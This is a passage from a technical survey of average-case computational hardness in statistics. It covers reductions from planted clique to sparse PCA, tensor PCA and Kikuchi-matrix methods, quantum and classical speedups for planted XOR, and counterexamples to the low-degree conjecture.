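With 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, the hard region runs from $\beta = 0.045$ to 0.2 when $k = 20$, from 0.1 to 1 when $k = 100$, and from 0.5 to 1 when $k = 2{,}500$. It is widest at $k = 100$, where fast algorithms need about 100 times as many samples as exhaustive search for the same $\beta$.

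For $k$ above $\sqrt n$, detection also depends on the signs in $x$. If all the nonzero entries are positive, the sum of all the entries of $\hat\Sigma$ reveals the planting below the upper boundary (Brennan and Bresler, 2019, *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*). This test does not work if the signs are random. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the same data, and all the nonzero entries positive, the sum is about 3.5 standard deviations above its null average. Like the count of friendships at the party with a dense group, the sum does not reveal which coordinates of $x$ are nonzero.

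### From a graph to a data table

An *average-case reduction* gives another kind of evidence that the middle region is hard. It is a fast procedure that turns random instances of one problem into correctly distributed random instances of another, without using any information about whether the original instance contains a planted signal or what that signal is.

A simple reduction from Brennan and Bresler doubles the dimension. For each sample $y$, it draws a fresh noise vector $w$ and places $(y+w)/\sqrt2$ and $(y-w)/\sqrt2$ side by side. The two halves have independent noise and both contain the hidden direction, so the result is a valid sample in $2n$ dimensions with $2k$ hidden coordinates and the same $\beta$. A fast algorithm for the larger problem would therefore solve the smaller one too.

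Berthet and Rigollet built the first reduction from planted clique to a general form of sparse PCA detection. It starts with a graph on $M$ vertices that may contain a planted clique of size $K$:

1. Pick $N$ random vertices to serve as samples and $M/2$ of the others to serve as coordinates. Keep only the edges between the two groups.
2. Make a table with a column for each sample and a row for each coordinate. Enter $+1$ for an edge and $-1$ for a missing edge.
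3. Add rows of coin flips until there are $n$ rows, then shuffle the rows.
4. Multiply each column by a random sign.

If the graph contains no planted clique, every entry is an independent coin flip, so every direction has variance 1. If it does, some of the columns and some of the rows belong to clique members. Such a column has the same value in all the clique's rows. Let $x$ have entries $1/\sqrt k$ in $k$ of those rows. The squared length of a clique member's column along $x$ is then $k$, while for other columns it averages 1. A column belongs to a clique member with probability $K/M$, so the variance along $x$ is

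$$1 + (k-1)\frac KM .$$

The random signs in step 4 keep the average of each entry at zero, which would otherwise give the clique's rows away.

The columns are still not quite independent, because the reduction draws the $N$ sample vertices without replacement, so each clique member it picks leaves fewer for the other columns. The *total variation distance* between the actual table and one with independent columns is the largest amount by which any test's probability of outputting "planted" can differ between the two. Berthet and Rigollet bound this distance by $16N/M$, so making $M$ a large constant multiple of $N$ keeps the error small.

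If $K$ is just below $\sqrt M$, the resulting $\beta$ is about $k/\sqrt M$, which is a constant times $k/\sqrt N$. A fast test that worked for $\beta$ smaller than this by a power of $k$ would detect cliques that no fast test can detect if the planted clique conjecture is true. The semidefinite test needs $\beta$ of about $k\sqrt{(\log n)/N}$, so the two bounds nearly match.

### Making the samples Gaussian

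This reduction produces tables that do not look like Gaussian data. For a graph with a million vertices and a clique of 500, with $N = 10{,}000$ and $k = 200$, only about five of the 10,000 columns belong to clique members. Those five have a squared projection onto $x$ of 200, while the rest average 1, so the overall variance along $x$ is about 1.1. In Gaussian data with that variance, each of those five columns would lie more than 13 standard deviations from the mean.

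Berthet and Rigollet therefore required a test to work for every distribution in a broad class, including ones with rare outliers, and their semidefinite test does. But the theorem does not rule out a better-performing test designed only for Gaussian data.

Wang and colleagues extended the argument from detecting $x$ to estimating it, again for a broad class of distributions. They measure error by the sine of the angle between $x$ and the estimate. Ignoring constants, an estimator with unlimited computation can achieve an error of $\sqrt{k\log n/(\beta^2N)}$, while their semidefinite program achieves $\sqrt{k^2\log n/(\beta^2N)}$. With 100,000 samples in the gene example, these errors are 0.04 and 0.19. If planted clique is hard, no fast estimator attains the smaller error in a certain range of sample sizes. With enough samples, a modified semidefinite program does attain it under extra assumptions.

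The first bound for truly Gaussian samples was a by-product of *Sparse CCA* (Gao, Ma and Zhou, 2014), which studies how to find linked directions in two sets of variables. The paper replaces the coin flips with suitable Gaussian numbers. This gives a weaker bound, which shows hardness only up to $\beta \approx k^2/N$ instead of $k/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 samples and $k = 50$, it covers values of $\beta$ up to 0.25, while the best fast algorithms need about 0.5. With $k = 20$, it covers only values up to 0.04, where the problem is already impossible.

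Brennan, Bresler and Wasim Huleihel obtained the same bound for a stricter form of the problem in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018). They multiplied the Gaussian table by a random rotation that mixes the samples. This leaves Gaussian noise unchanged and spreads the clique's contribution evenly over all the samples, so no column is an outlier. The bound matches the best algorithms when $k$ is above $\sqrt N$ and $n$ is at most proportional to $N$, but not for sparser directions.

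Brennan and Bresler explain the loss with a rough count. A clique of size $k$ changes about $k^2$ entries of the adjacency matrix by a constant amount, so the signal's squared length is about $k^2$. In a table of samples, the signal $\sqrt\beta\,g\,x$ has total squared length about $N\beta$, so a reduction that preserves length cannot make $\beta$ larger than about $k^2/N$. In the covariance matrix, rescaled so that the noise has variance 1, the signal is $\beta\sqrt N\,xx^\top$, with squared length $\beta^2N$. Setting this equal to $k^2$ gives $\beta = k/\sqrt N$, the computational threshold.

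Their reduction therefore turns the graph into a covariance matrix and then produces samples from it. They convert the edges to Gaussian numbers and fill in the diagonal, which an adjacency matrix lacks. They also have to reproduce the dependence among the entries of a covariance matrix. They then multiply the matrix's square root by a random set of perpendicular unit vectors, which gives samples with the right distribution without using the clique's location.

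This reduction needs a much weaker assumption than the planted clique conjecture. If cliques are hard to detect only up to size $M^\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ well below $1/2$, fast algorithms for sparse PCA still cannot beat $\beta \approx k/\sqrt N$ when $k$ is below both $N^{\alpha/3}$ and $n^\alpha$. The earlier reductions showed no gap once $\alpha$ was $1/3$ or less.

This is because an edge inside a clique differs from a coin flip by the same amount whatever the clique's size. Similarly, at the threshold for sparse PCA, the signal $\beta/k$ in each entry of the covariance matrix is about equal to the noise $1/\sqrt N$. Small cliques therefore also lead to sparse PCA problems at the threshold.

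Brennan and Bresler's second theorem assumes the full conjecture and proves a computational lower bound that matches the best algorithms at every sparsity, for a version of the problem in which $k$ and $\beta$ may vary slightly. For exact $k$ and $\beta$ and positive entries, they left the range of $k$ between $N^{1/3}$ and $N^{1/2}$ open. In 2020 they extended such reductions to many other statistical problems, starting from versions of planted clique in which the solver has partial information about the clique's location.

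### What a reduction can and cannot prove

A reduction covers every fast algorithm, whereas a low-degree or sum-of-squares bound covers only one family. But a reduction transfers only as much hardness as the original problem has. Exhaustive search finds a planted clique in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, so a reduction from planted clique cannot rule out a similar running time for sparse PCA, even where the best known algorithms are much slower. Brennan and Bresler avoid this limit by starting from a graph with a hidden group of vertices that are only slightly more likely to be connected to each other. No $n^{O(\log n)}$ algorithm is known for that problem, and if none exists, none exists for sparse PCA when $\beta$ is slightly below the threshold.

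A one-way reduction also doesn't show that the two problems are equally hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for small planted cliques, the evidence from the reduction would weaken, but sparse PCA could still be hard. Showing that the problems are equivalent would also require a reduction from sparse PCA to planted clique, and Brennan and Bresler listed finding one as an open problem.

### Two models with the same difficulty

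Bresler and Harbuzova proved the first two-way result between well-studied statistical models. It links sparse PCA to the *spiked Wigner model*, whose input is a single $n\times n$ matrix $\lambda xx^\top + W$, where $W$ is symmetric Gaussian noise. The two models correspond when $\lambda = \beta\sqrt N$. Unlike the entries of $W$, those of a sample covariance matrix are dependent, because they all come from the same samples. Researchers had therefore studied the models separately. Sum-of-squares lower bounds for sparse PCA, for example, appeared five years after those for the spiked Wigner model.

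Earlier reductions turned the spiked Wigner model into sparse PCA for some parameters, but a reduction in the other direction was missing. Its difficulty depends on the number of samples $N$. When $N$ is much larger than $n^3$, the entries of the rescaled covariance matrix are so weakly dependent that the matrix already has almost the spiked Wigner distribution. When $N$ is only much larger than $n^2$, the reduction splits the data into two copies with independent noise, as in the dimension-doubling example, and multiplies one copy by the other.

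For still smaller $N$, down to about $n$, the reduction replaces the columns of one copy with perpendicular unit vectors before multiplying. This makes the noise in the product independent. Most of the proof shows that the hidden direction survives this replacement, which is difficult because each new vector depends on all the previous ones.

Combined with the earlier reductions, this shows that the two models are equally hard throughout the hard region when $N$ is much larger than $n^3$. For 10,000 genes, that means more than a trillion samples. When $N$ is proportional to $n$, the equivalence holds along the computational threshold. For sample sizes between $n$ and $n^3$, the reductions from the spiked Wigner model to sparse PCA do not yet cover the whole threshold. Where the equivalence holds, it does not depend on the planted clique conjecture. A faster algorithm for one model would give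 a faster algorithm for the other, even if both take more than polynomial time.

Choi and colleagues proved a different kind of transfer, which carries low-degree bounds for hidden structures in graphs from one type of noise to another. If a single entry has the same chi-square divergence in two models, their low-degree calculations agree up to constant factors, under a condition on the degree. This divergence measures how far the entry's planted distribution is from its null distribution. For example, raising the probability of an edge from $1/2$ to $3/4$ gives the same divergence as shifting a standard normal variable by 0.47. Because the method does not convert data, it does not automatically turn an algorithm for one model into an algorithm for the other, as a reduction would.

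## Tensor principal component analysis

The spiked Wigner model hides a direction $x$ in a square table with one number for each pair of coordinates. *Tensor principal component analysis* (tensor PCA) hides it in a three-dimensional array, or *tensor*, with one number for each triple. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* that such arrays also arise when statisticians fit Gaussian mixtures or topic models using higher-order correlations.

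Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, introduced the standard model. For a random unit vector $x$ in $n$ dimensions, the solver sees

$$Y_{ijk} = \lambda\,x_ix_jx_k + Z_{ijk},$$

where the $Z_{ijk}$ are independent standard normal numbers. Under the null distribution, $\lambda = 0$. With $n = 10{,}000$, a typical coordinate of $x$ is about 0.01, so at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the signal in a single entry is about 0.001, against noise of size 1. But the array has a trillion entries.

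The *order* of an array is its number of indices, so a matrix has order 2. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the following signal strengths $\lambda$ are enough for each type of method:

| Method | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 3, $n$ = 10,000 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{1/2}$ | 100 | $n^{1/2}$ |
| Eigenvectors of the flattened array | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{3/4}$ | 1,000 | $n$ |
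| Gradient ascent or message passing from a random start | $n^{1/2}$ | $n$ | 10,000 | $n^{3/2}$ |

For a random direction hidden in a matrix, the three thresholds coincide. From order 3 onwards they separate.

### Searching and flattening

Exhaustive search scores each unit vector $v$ by the sum of $Y_{ijk}v_iv_jv_k$ over all triples. The score equals $\lambda(v\cdot x)^3$ plus a standard normal random variable, so the true direction scores about $\lambda$. The number of substantially different directions grows exponentially with $n$, and the best of them scores about $1.66\sqrt n$ by chance, or 166 when $n = 10{,}000$. The search therefore works once $\lambda$ is well above that. Montanari and Richard also proved that no estimator is accurate when $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{n/10}$, or about 32 for the same $n$.

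The fast method *flattens* the array into a matrix $M$ with a row for each $i$ and a column for each pair $(j,k)$, then computes the top eigenvector of $MM^\top$. The signal contributes $\lambda^2xx^\top$ to this $n\times n$ matrix. Noise adds about $n^2$ to every diagonal entry, which doesn't affect the eigenvectors. Noise also makes each off-diagonal entry a sum of $n^2$ random products, with a standard deviation of $n$. A symmetric matrix of such entries has eigenvalues up to about $2n^{3/2}$. As in the spiked Wigner model, the top eigenvector starts to align with $x$ when the signal reaches half the largest noise eigenvalue, at $\lambda^2 = n^{3/2}$, or $\lambda = n^{3/4}$.

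For order 3, Montanari and Richard could prove only that flattening works for signal strengths above about $n$, but a heuristic argument and simulations suggested a threshold of $n^{3/4}$. *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs* (Hopkins, Shi and Steurer, 2015) confirmed this value by deriving essentially the same algorithm from a sum-of-squares program. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (Li, 2025) lists sum-of-squares lower bounds, low-degree bounds and a reduction from a variant of planted clique as evidence that fast algorithms cannot do much better.

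### Why local methods need a stronger signal

*Tensor power iteration* starts with a random unit vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with the vector whose $i$-th coordinate is $\sum_{j,k} Y_{ijk}v_jv_k$, rescaled to length 1. Before rescaling, the new vector is

$$\lambda\,(v\cdot x)^2\,x + g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of $n$ standard normal numbers at the first step. In 10,000 dimensions, a random start has an overlap $v\cdot x$ of about 0.01. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the signal moves the vector by 0.1 towards $x$, while the noise moves it by about 1 towards or away from $x$. The new guess is hardly better than a random one. The signal matches the noise only when $\lambda$ reaches $n$.

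For a matrix, the signal term is $\lambda\,(v\cdot x)\,x$. The small overlap $v\cdot x$ is not squared, so $\lambda = \sqrt n$ is enough, and repeated multiplication amplifies the signal.

For tensors, the only difficulty is finding a good enough starting guess. If we treat the noise as independent at every step, the iteration improves any guess whose overlap with $x$ is above about $\sqrt n/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ this threshold is 0.1, and an overlap of 0.2 grows to 0.37, 0.81 and 0.99 in three steps. Montanari and Richard therefore suggested starting from the result of flattening. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, prove that when $\lambda$ is of larger order than the statistical threshold, one step turns any guess with a fixed positive overlap into a nearly perfect one. The best fast algorithm should therefore find either almost nothing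 or almost all of $x$, whereas for matrices the best overlap rises gradually with $\lambda$.

Gradient ascent has the same problem. Statistical physicists had studied the noise part of the score under the name *spherical p-spin model* and predicted that it has exponentially many local maxima. Montanari and Richard expected a local search to get stuck at one of these unless it starts close enough to $x$.

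### Averaging away the noise

Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, repaired gradient methods by averaging the gradient over many random points that have the same overlap with the current guess, instead of using the gradient at one point. Their algorithm reaches the same threshold as flattening.

Averaging the first step over all directions shows why. The average of $v_jv_k$ over random unit vectors is $1/n$ if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, so the averaged update is $\frac1n\sum_j Y_{ijj}$. Its signal part is $(\lambda/n)x$ and its noise part has length about 1, so its overlap with $x$ is about $\lambda/n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 2{,}000$, the overlap is 0.2, compared with about 0.01 for a random start, and 0.05 is enough for power iteration to continue. In general, $\lambda/n$ exceeds the required $\sqrt n/\lambda$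 when $\lambda$ is above $n^{3/4}$.

Random walks can also be improved. *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (2026) studies a walk that changes one coordinate at a time, for hidden vectors whose coordinates all have the same size. The walk's temperature controls how readily it accepts bad moves. From a random start, the walk finds $x$ in polynomial time above the flattening threshold if it gradually lowers its temperature and averages over the states it visits. The second part of that work (2026) proves the same for Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient ascent with added noise, on the sphere. At a fixed temperature and without averaging, Langevin dynamics needs $\lambda$ of order $n$. The plain walk's failure was therefore poor evidence that the problem is hard, as with the Metropolis process for cliques.

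### The Kikuchi matrix

Wein and colleagues found a family of spectral methods that work with weaker signals but take longer to run. They are simplest for an order-4 array whose hidden vector has coordinates $x_i = s_i/\sqrt n$, with random signs $s_i = \pm1$.

The *Kikuchi matrix* has a row and a column for each set of $l$ coordinates. If exactly four coordinates belong to only one of the sets $S$ and $T$, the entry in row $S$ and column $T$ is the array entry for those four. All other entries are 0. For example, with $l = 6$, the sets $\{1,2,3,4,5,6\}$ and $\{1,2,3,4,7,8\}$ give the entry $Y_{5678}$.

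Now let $u_S$ be the product of the signs $s_i$ over the set $S$. In the example, the signs of the shared coordinates cancel, so $u_Su_T = s_5s_6s_7s_8$, which is the hidden pattern in $Y_{5678}$. The vector $u$ is therefore an eigenvector of the signal part of the matrix. Each row has $d = \binom l2\binom{n-l}2$ usable entries, and each contains a signal of size $\lambda/n^2$, so the eigenvalue is $\lambda d/n^2$. A standard bound limits the eigenvalues of the noise to about $\sqrt{d\,l\log n}$. Since $d$ is about $l^2n^2/4$, the signal wins once

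$$\lambda \gtrsim n\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{l}} .$$

For $l = 2$, this is almost the same as flattening the array into an $n^2\times n^2$ matrix. Quadrupling $l$ halves the signal the method needs, but the running time grows as $n^{O(l)}$. With $n = 10{,}000$, going from $l = 2$ to $l = 8$ increases the number of rows from 50 million to about $2.5\times10^{27}$. If $l$ grows in proportion to $n$, the method reaches the statistical threshold, up to logarithmic factors, in exponential time. For order 3, a related matrix gives a threshold of about $n^{3/4}/l^{1/4}$.

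To recover $x$, the algorithm computes the top eigenvector of the Kikuchi matrix, whose entries are indexed by sets of coordinates. For each $i$ and $j$, it combines the entries for pairs of sets that differ in just those two coordinates to estimate whether $s_i$ and $s_j$ agree. The estimate of $x$ is the top eigenvector of the resulting $n\times n$ matrix.

The matrix comes from the Kikuchi free energy, a concept in statistical physics that extends belief propagation from single variables and pairs to larger sets. Ordinary message passing performs much worse than sum-of-squares programs on tensor PCA, and this had cast doubt on the physics approach. Wein and colleagues showed that messages between larger sets achieve the same trade-off between running time and signal strength as sum-of-squares programs.

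### No sharp threshold

The factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows with $n$, so it eventually outweighs any gain from raising $l$ from one fixed value to another. This left open whether a larger polynomial running time could lower the required signal. *Randomstrasse101* listed the conjecture that it could.

In *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, Kothari and Xu (2025) proved the conjecture by removing the logarithm. The Kikuchi matrix is difficult to analyse because it reuses the same random numbers. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $l = 6$, it has more than $10^{21}$ rows but only about $4\times10^{14}$ different noise values. They showed that this reuse increases the largest noise eigenvalue by a factor of about $\sqrt l$ compared with independent entries, but not by a factor that grows with $n$. For order 4, the threshold is therefore a constant times $n/\sqrt l$.

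Li reached the same conclusion with a different algorithm, which counts weighted patterns, much like the signed counts used for planted clique. Each link in a pattern joins as many vertices as the array has indices, and each vertex is in exactly two links. For a matrix, the only connected pattern of this kind on a given number of vertices is a cycle. For higher orders, the number of patterns grows faster than exponentially with the number of vertices, so counting richer families of patterns can detect weaker signals.

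Tensor PCA of order 3 can thus be solved in polynomial time when the signal-to-noise ratio is any fixed multiple of $n^{3/4}$, however small, but the exponent of the running time rises as the multiple falls. The same is true of finding a planted clique whose size is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$.

Fu and Sohn (2026), in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, proved a matching limit for recovery. For order 4, when $\lambda$ is below a constant times $n/\sqrt D$, polynomials of degree $D$ do essentially no better than a guess that ignores the data. For order 3, the limit is $n^{3/4}/D^{1/4}$. These are the Kikuchi thresholds with $D$ in place of $l$. The theorem applies to hidden vectors whose coordinates are drawn independently from almost any fixed distribution with mean zero.

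Fu and Sohn found a sharp threshold for a sparse version in which the nonzero coordinates of $x$ are all equal and positive. Each coordinate is nonzero with probability $\rho$, and the hidden set is much larger than $\sqrt n$ but a vanishing fraction of $n$. For order 3, the threshold is

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{n}{e\rho}} .$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is about 192. Even polynomials of degree $n^\delta$, for some small constant $\delta$, fail below the threshold, while above it a polynomial-time algorithm finds almost the whole set. The problem is easier than ordinary tensor PCA because a guess with equal coordinates already has an overlap of $\sqrt\rho$ with $x$, or about 0.32 in this example.

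For order 2, the corresponding formula is $\sqrt{n/e}$, the size below which Deshpande and Montanari's message passing no longer finds cliques. Kunisky and Mao's algorithms find smaller cliques, which is consistent with the sharp threshold because that threshold applies only to hidden sets much larger than $\sqrt n$.

### Noisy XOR equations

The Kikuchi matrix also works for planted XOR equations with errors. Suppose each of $m$ equations gives the product of four unknown signs, and slightly more than half of the equations are correct. The entry for sets $S$ and $T$ is now the right-hand side of the equation on the four variables in which they differ, or 0 if there is none. This turns each four-variable equation into many two-variable equations, whose variables are the products $u_S$ and $u_T$.

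For $q$ variables per equation, the method needs about $n(n/l)^{q/2-1}$ equations, up to a logarithmic factor. Algorithms that refute random XOR formulas have the same trade-off. Kammerlander and colleagues report that recent work has removed the logarithm for XOR as well. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR* (2026) gives guarantees for detection and for approximate and exact recovery. Recovery may not require the enormous matrix. *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off* (2026) keeps this trade-off while computing eigenvectors only of an $n\times n$ matrix, built by listing cycles of equations.

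### Quantum speedups and a classical reply

A classical computer needs about $n^l$ steps just to write down a vector with an entry for each set of $l$ coordinates, while a quantum computer can represent it with about $l\log_2 n$ quantum bits. In *Classical and Quantum Algorithms for Tensor Principal Component Analysis* (2019), Matthew Hastings used this representation to find the large eigenvalue in about $n^{l/4}$ steps, the fourth root of the classical time.

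The speedup comes from two square-root reductions in the number of repetitions. *Phase estimation*, a quantum procedure for measuring eigenvalues, finds the planted eigenvalue with probability equal to the squared overlap between the starting state and the corresponding eigenvectors. For a random state, this is about $n^{-l}$. *Amplitude amplification*, the technique behind Grover's search algorithm, reduces the number of repetitions from about $n^l$ to about $n^{l/2}$. Hastings obtained the second reduction by building the starting state from several copies of the data array, which is slightly correlated with the hidden pattern. This raises the probability to about $n^{-l/2}$. A better starting state hardly helps the classical algorithm, because a single multiplication by the matrix already takes about $n^l$ steps.

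*Quartic quantum speedups for planted inference* (Schmidhuber, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to XOR equations and simplifies the proof. It builds the matrix from nearly all the equations and the starting state from the few that remain, so that the two don't depend on the same noise. In the paper's example, there are $0.25\,n^2\ln n$ equations, each with four variables and a 62.5% probability of being correct. The Kikuchi method with $l = 32$ then takes about $n^{32}$ steps, and the quantum algorithm about $n^{10}$. For 1,000 variables, the matrix has around $2\times10^{60}$ rows, but about 320 quantum bits can represent a vector of that length.

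Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that $n^{32}$ is the best possible classical time. They estimate that a quantum computer would need $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ Toffoli gates, which are basic quantum operations, to solve instances too hard for classical computers. Running these gates one after another, at a million per second, would take 30 to 300 years.

*A Classical Quadratic Speedup for Planted kXOR* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2025) soon reduced the classical time to about $n^{l/2}$ for equations with many variables. The algorithm takes random walks on a graph whose vertices are the sets of $l$ variables. All the walks start at the same set, and each step uses one equation to move to another set. By the birthday paradox, about $n^{l/2}$ walks are enough for two of them to end at the same set.

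Those two walks form a loop. As in Feige, Kim and Ofek's refutations, all the variables cancel when the equations that appear an odd number of times in the loop are multiplied together. The product is only slightly biased on planted data, so the algorithm combines many loops.

This reduces the quantum advantage from a fourth power to a square when $q$ is large. For $q = 4$, the constants in Gupta and colleagues' analysis are too large for their algorithm to be competitive, so the fourth-power advantage over the best known classical algorithm remains. Their algorithm also needs as much memory as time.

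In *Accelerating Classical and Quantum Tensor PCA*, Hastings (2026) proposed halving $l$ for both classical and quantum computers and building the quantum state in stages, which would have raised the quantum advantage to a sixth power. But a new bound on the noise eigenvalues improved the guarantees of the older algorithms, and Hastings added a note saying that the speedup was no longer provable. The speedup would still hold if the matrix had few enough eigenvalues near the new bound.

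According to Kammerlander and colleagues, the proven quantum advantage for tensor PCA is closest to a fourth power just below the computational threshold, when $l$ is a large constant or grows slowly. The advantage is smaller for small $l$, because other parts of the running time matter more, and it also shrinks nearer the statistical threshold but stays above a square. The exponent in the running time is still proportional to $l$, so these quantum algorithms also take more than polynomial time when $l$ grows with $n$.

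## Cases where the predicted hardness was wrong

Low-degree and sum-of-squares (SoS) bounds match the limits of the known fast algorithms for planted clique, sparse PCA and tensor PCA. For several other planted problems, these bounds suggested hardness, but researchers later found fast algorithms. Some of these algorithms fail when the data contain even a little noise, so they don't contradict Hopkins's low-degree conjecture. Others still work with noise, and one of them solves a problem that meets every condition of the conjecture.

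### Exact relations in noisy-looking data

For a long time, the only known exceptions were noiseless equations that Gaussian elimination can solve. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) found an exception in data that look noisy. The solver receives random points in $n$ dimensions whose coordinate along a hidden direction $u$ is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. In every perpendicular direction, the points are standard Gaussian. The variance is 1 in all directions, so PCA cannot detect $u$. The best earlier algorithms needed about $n^2$ points, and low-degree polynomials fail with fewer.

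Zadik and colleagues need only $n+1$ points. Any $n+1$ vectors $z_i$ in $n$ dimensions satisfy some linear relation $\sum_i \lambda_i z_i = 0$, and the solver can compute its coefficients. Taking the inner product with $u$ replaces each $z_i$ by its hidden sign $x_i$:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i x_i = 0 .$$

The solver now has to split $n+1$ known numbers into two groups with equal sums. If the numbers are random and have enough digits, only the true split gives equal sums. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm finds it in polynomial time by searching for a short vector in a *lattice*, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. In 100 dimensions, 101 points are enough, rather than about 10,000.

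In *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) independently found a similar algorithm that tolerates tiny errors in the hidden coordinates. It uses $2n$ points, which satisfy $n$ independent relations, so a false solution is much less likely to fit by accident. The errors must still be below about $2^{-n}$, or $10^{-30}$ in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. In a close variant of the problem, the search is provably hard with errors of size $1/n^c$ if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

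Hopkins's conjecture concerns data with noise added independently of the signal. Here the Gaussian noise is large in other directions but zero along $u$, and adding a little noise along $u$ makes LLL fail. Bandeira and colleagues' argument about certifying bounds still holds because the variance along their hidden direction is small but not zero.

### Codes that survive noise

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can repair damaged bits. In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, Holmgren and Wein (2020) replace $n$ coin flips with a random $n$-bit codeword. In the codes they use, any set of fewer than $n/30$ bits looks like independent coin flips, so polynomials of degree below $n/30$ cannot distinguish the codeword from coin flips. But a fast decoder can correct about $n/60$ errors, so a test can run the decoder and check whether the string is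 close to a codeword, which a random string almost never is.

This example lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires, because the decoder has to know the position of each bit. For real-valued data, Holmgren and Wein restored the symmetry by storing each symbol and its position in the digits of a single number. Hopkins's noise replaces some of the numbers but leaves every digit of the others unchanged, so the decoder still works, which refuted the conjecture for real-valued data. Holmgren and Wein proposed adding a little noise to every number instead, which prevents this encoding from working.

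*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* gives a decoder for systems of XOR equations in which a third of the equations are wrong. The groups of variables that appear together in an equation expand so well that low-degree and SoS bounds predict hardness. Since Alekhnovich's work in 2003, cryptographers had suspected that expansion alone was enough to make such systems hard. The decoder runs in time polynomial in the number of equations, but that number grows faster than any power of the number of variables. The groups are fixed and highly structured, so the result does not apply to random groups.

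### Hiding a code in a shuffled graph

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a code that survives shuffling. For a graph with a million vertices, the construction is roughly as follows:

1. Pick a random polynomial $p$ with $m$ coefficients, using arithmetic on a finite set of $2^{20}$ symbols.
2. Set aside 40 special vertices. Give each of 500,000 other vertices a random symbol $\alpha$ and compute $p(\alpha)$.
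3. Write $\alpha$ and $p(\alpha)$ as 20 bits each. These 40 bits determine which special vertices the vertex is adjacent to.
4. Toss coins for all other pairs and shuffle the vertices.

Any $m-1$ edges look like coin flips, because a random polynomial with $m$ coefficients takes independent values at any $m-1$ different points. Buhai and colleagues can make $m$ almost as large as $n$, so the rule relating degree to running time predicts nearly exponential time.

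A solver who knew the special vertices and their order could read off the points $(\alpha, p(\alpha))$. If noise resamples 1% of the pairs, about two thirds of the points remain untouched. A *list-decoding* algorithm, which finds every polynomial that passes through enough of the given points, then recovers $p$. Trying every ordered choice of 40 vertices takes about $10^{240}$ attempts. In general, the search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ time, which is impractical but far less than predicted. This attack refuted the conjecture for running times above polynomial but left the polynomial-time version open.

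Buhai and colleagues also built two matrix distributions that a test can tell apart by the largest eigenvalue, even with noise, although polynomials of degree up to about $n^{1/3}$ cannot distinguish them. Null matrices have no positive eigenvalue, while planted ones have a tiny positive one. Low-degree polynomials capture spectral methods only when the planted eigenvalue stands out by a fixed percentage. The conjecture does not cover this example because the null entries are not independent, but researchers often apply the low-degree method to null distributions with dependent entries.

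### A fast test that meets every condition

In July 2026, Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, eliminated the search for special vertices. The simplest version of the planted distribution has these steps:

1. Give each vertex a fixed label with order $\log n$ bits.
2. Expand each label into a string with order $(\log n)^3$ bits. Each new bit is a fixed polynomial of degree at most 3 in the label's bits, modulo 2.
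3. Fill a symmetric table $B$ with coin flips, one for each pair of positions in the long strings, and put zeros on its diagonal. Make vertices with strings $v$ and $w$ adjacent if $\sum_{a,b} B_{ab}v_aw_b$ is odd.
4. Shuffle the vertices.

Mao chooses the labels and polynomials so that no small set of long strings sums to zero modulo 2. Any collection of up to about $(\log n)^2$ edges then consists of independent coin flips, so the low-degree advantage up to that degree is exactly 1, its minimum. Replacing the 3 with a larger number raises the degree to any desired power of $\log n$.

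The test uses a constant multiple of $\log n$ vertices as *anchors* and $\sqrt n$ others:

1. For each of the other vertices, list which anchors it is adjacent to, as a string of bits.
2. Extend the string with products of its bits, up to a certain number at a time.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the extended strings add up to zero modulo 2. If so, output "planted".

In a null graph, the products make the strings long enough that they are almost certainly independent. Without the products, $\sqrt n$ strings of about $\log n$ bits would always be dependent. In a planted graph, each bit is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the vertex's short label. A product of $s$ such bits has degree at most $3s$, and because the label is short, there are relatively few independent polynomials of that degree. The strings therefore lie in a space with fewer than $\sqrt n$ dimensions,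 so some of them must add up to zero.

Noise usually makes Gaussian elimination fail, but here each vertex's original string depends on only order $\log n$ edges, so many strings remain intact if the noise rate is low enough. There are more of these intact strings than dimensions in their space, so some of them still add up to zero. The damaged strings cannot change that, and the test does not have to identify them.

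The null edges are independent, relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution, and the advantage is bounded at a high enough degree. The test works at a fixed positive noise rate and runs in order $n^2$ time, about the time needed to read the graph. The conjecture ruled out fast tests at every noise rate, so one rate is enough to refute it. For an explicit version of the construction, the constants in the proof allow noise to resample only about four pairs in a billion.

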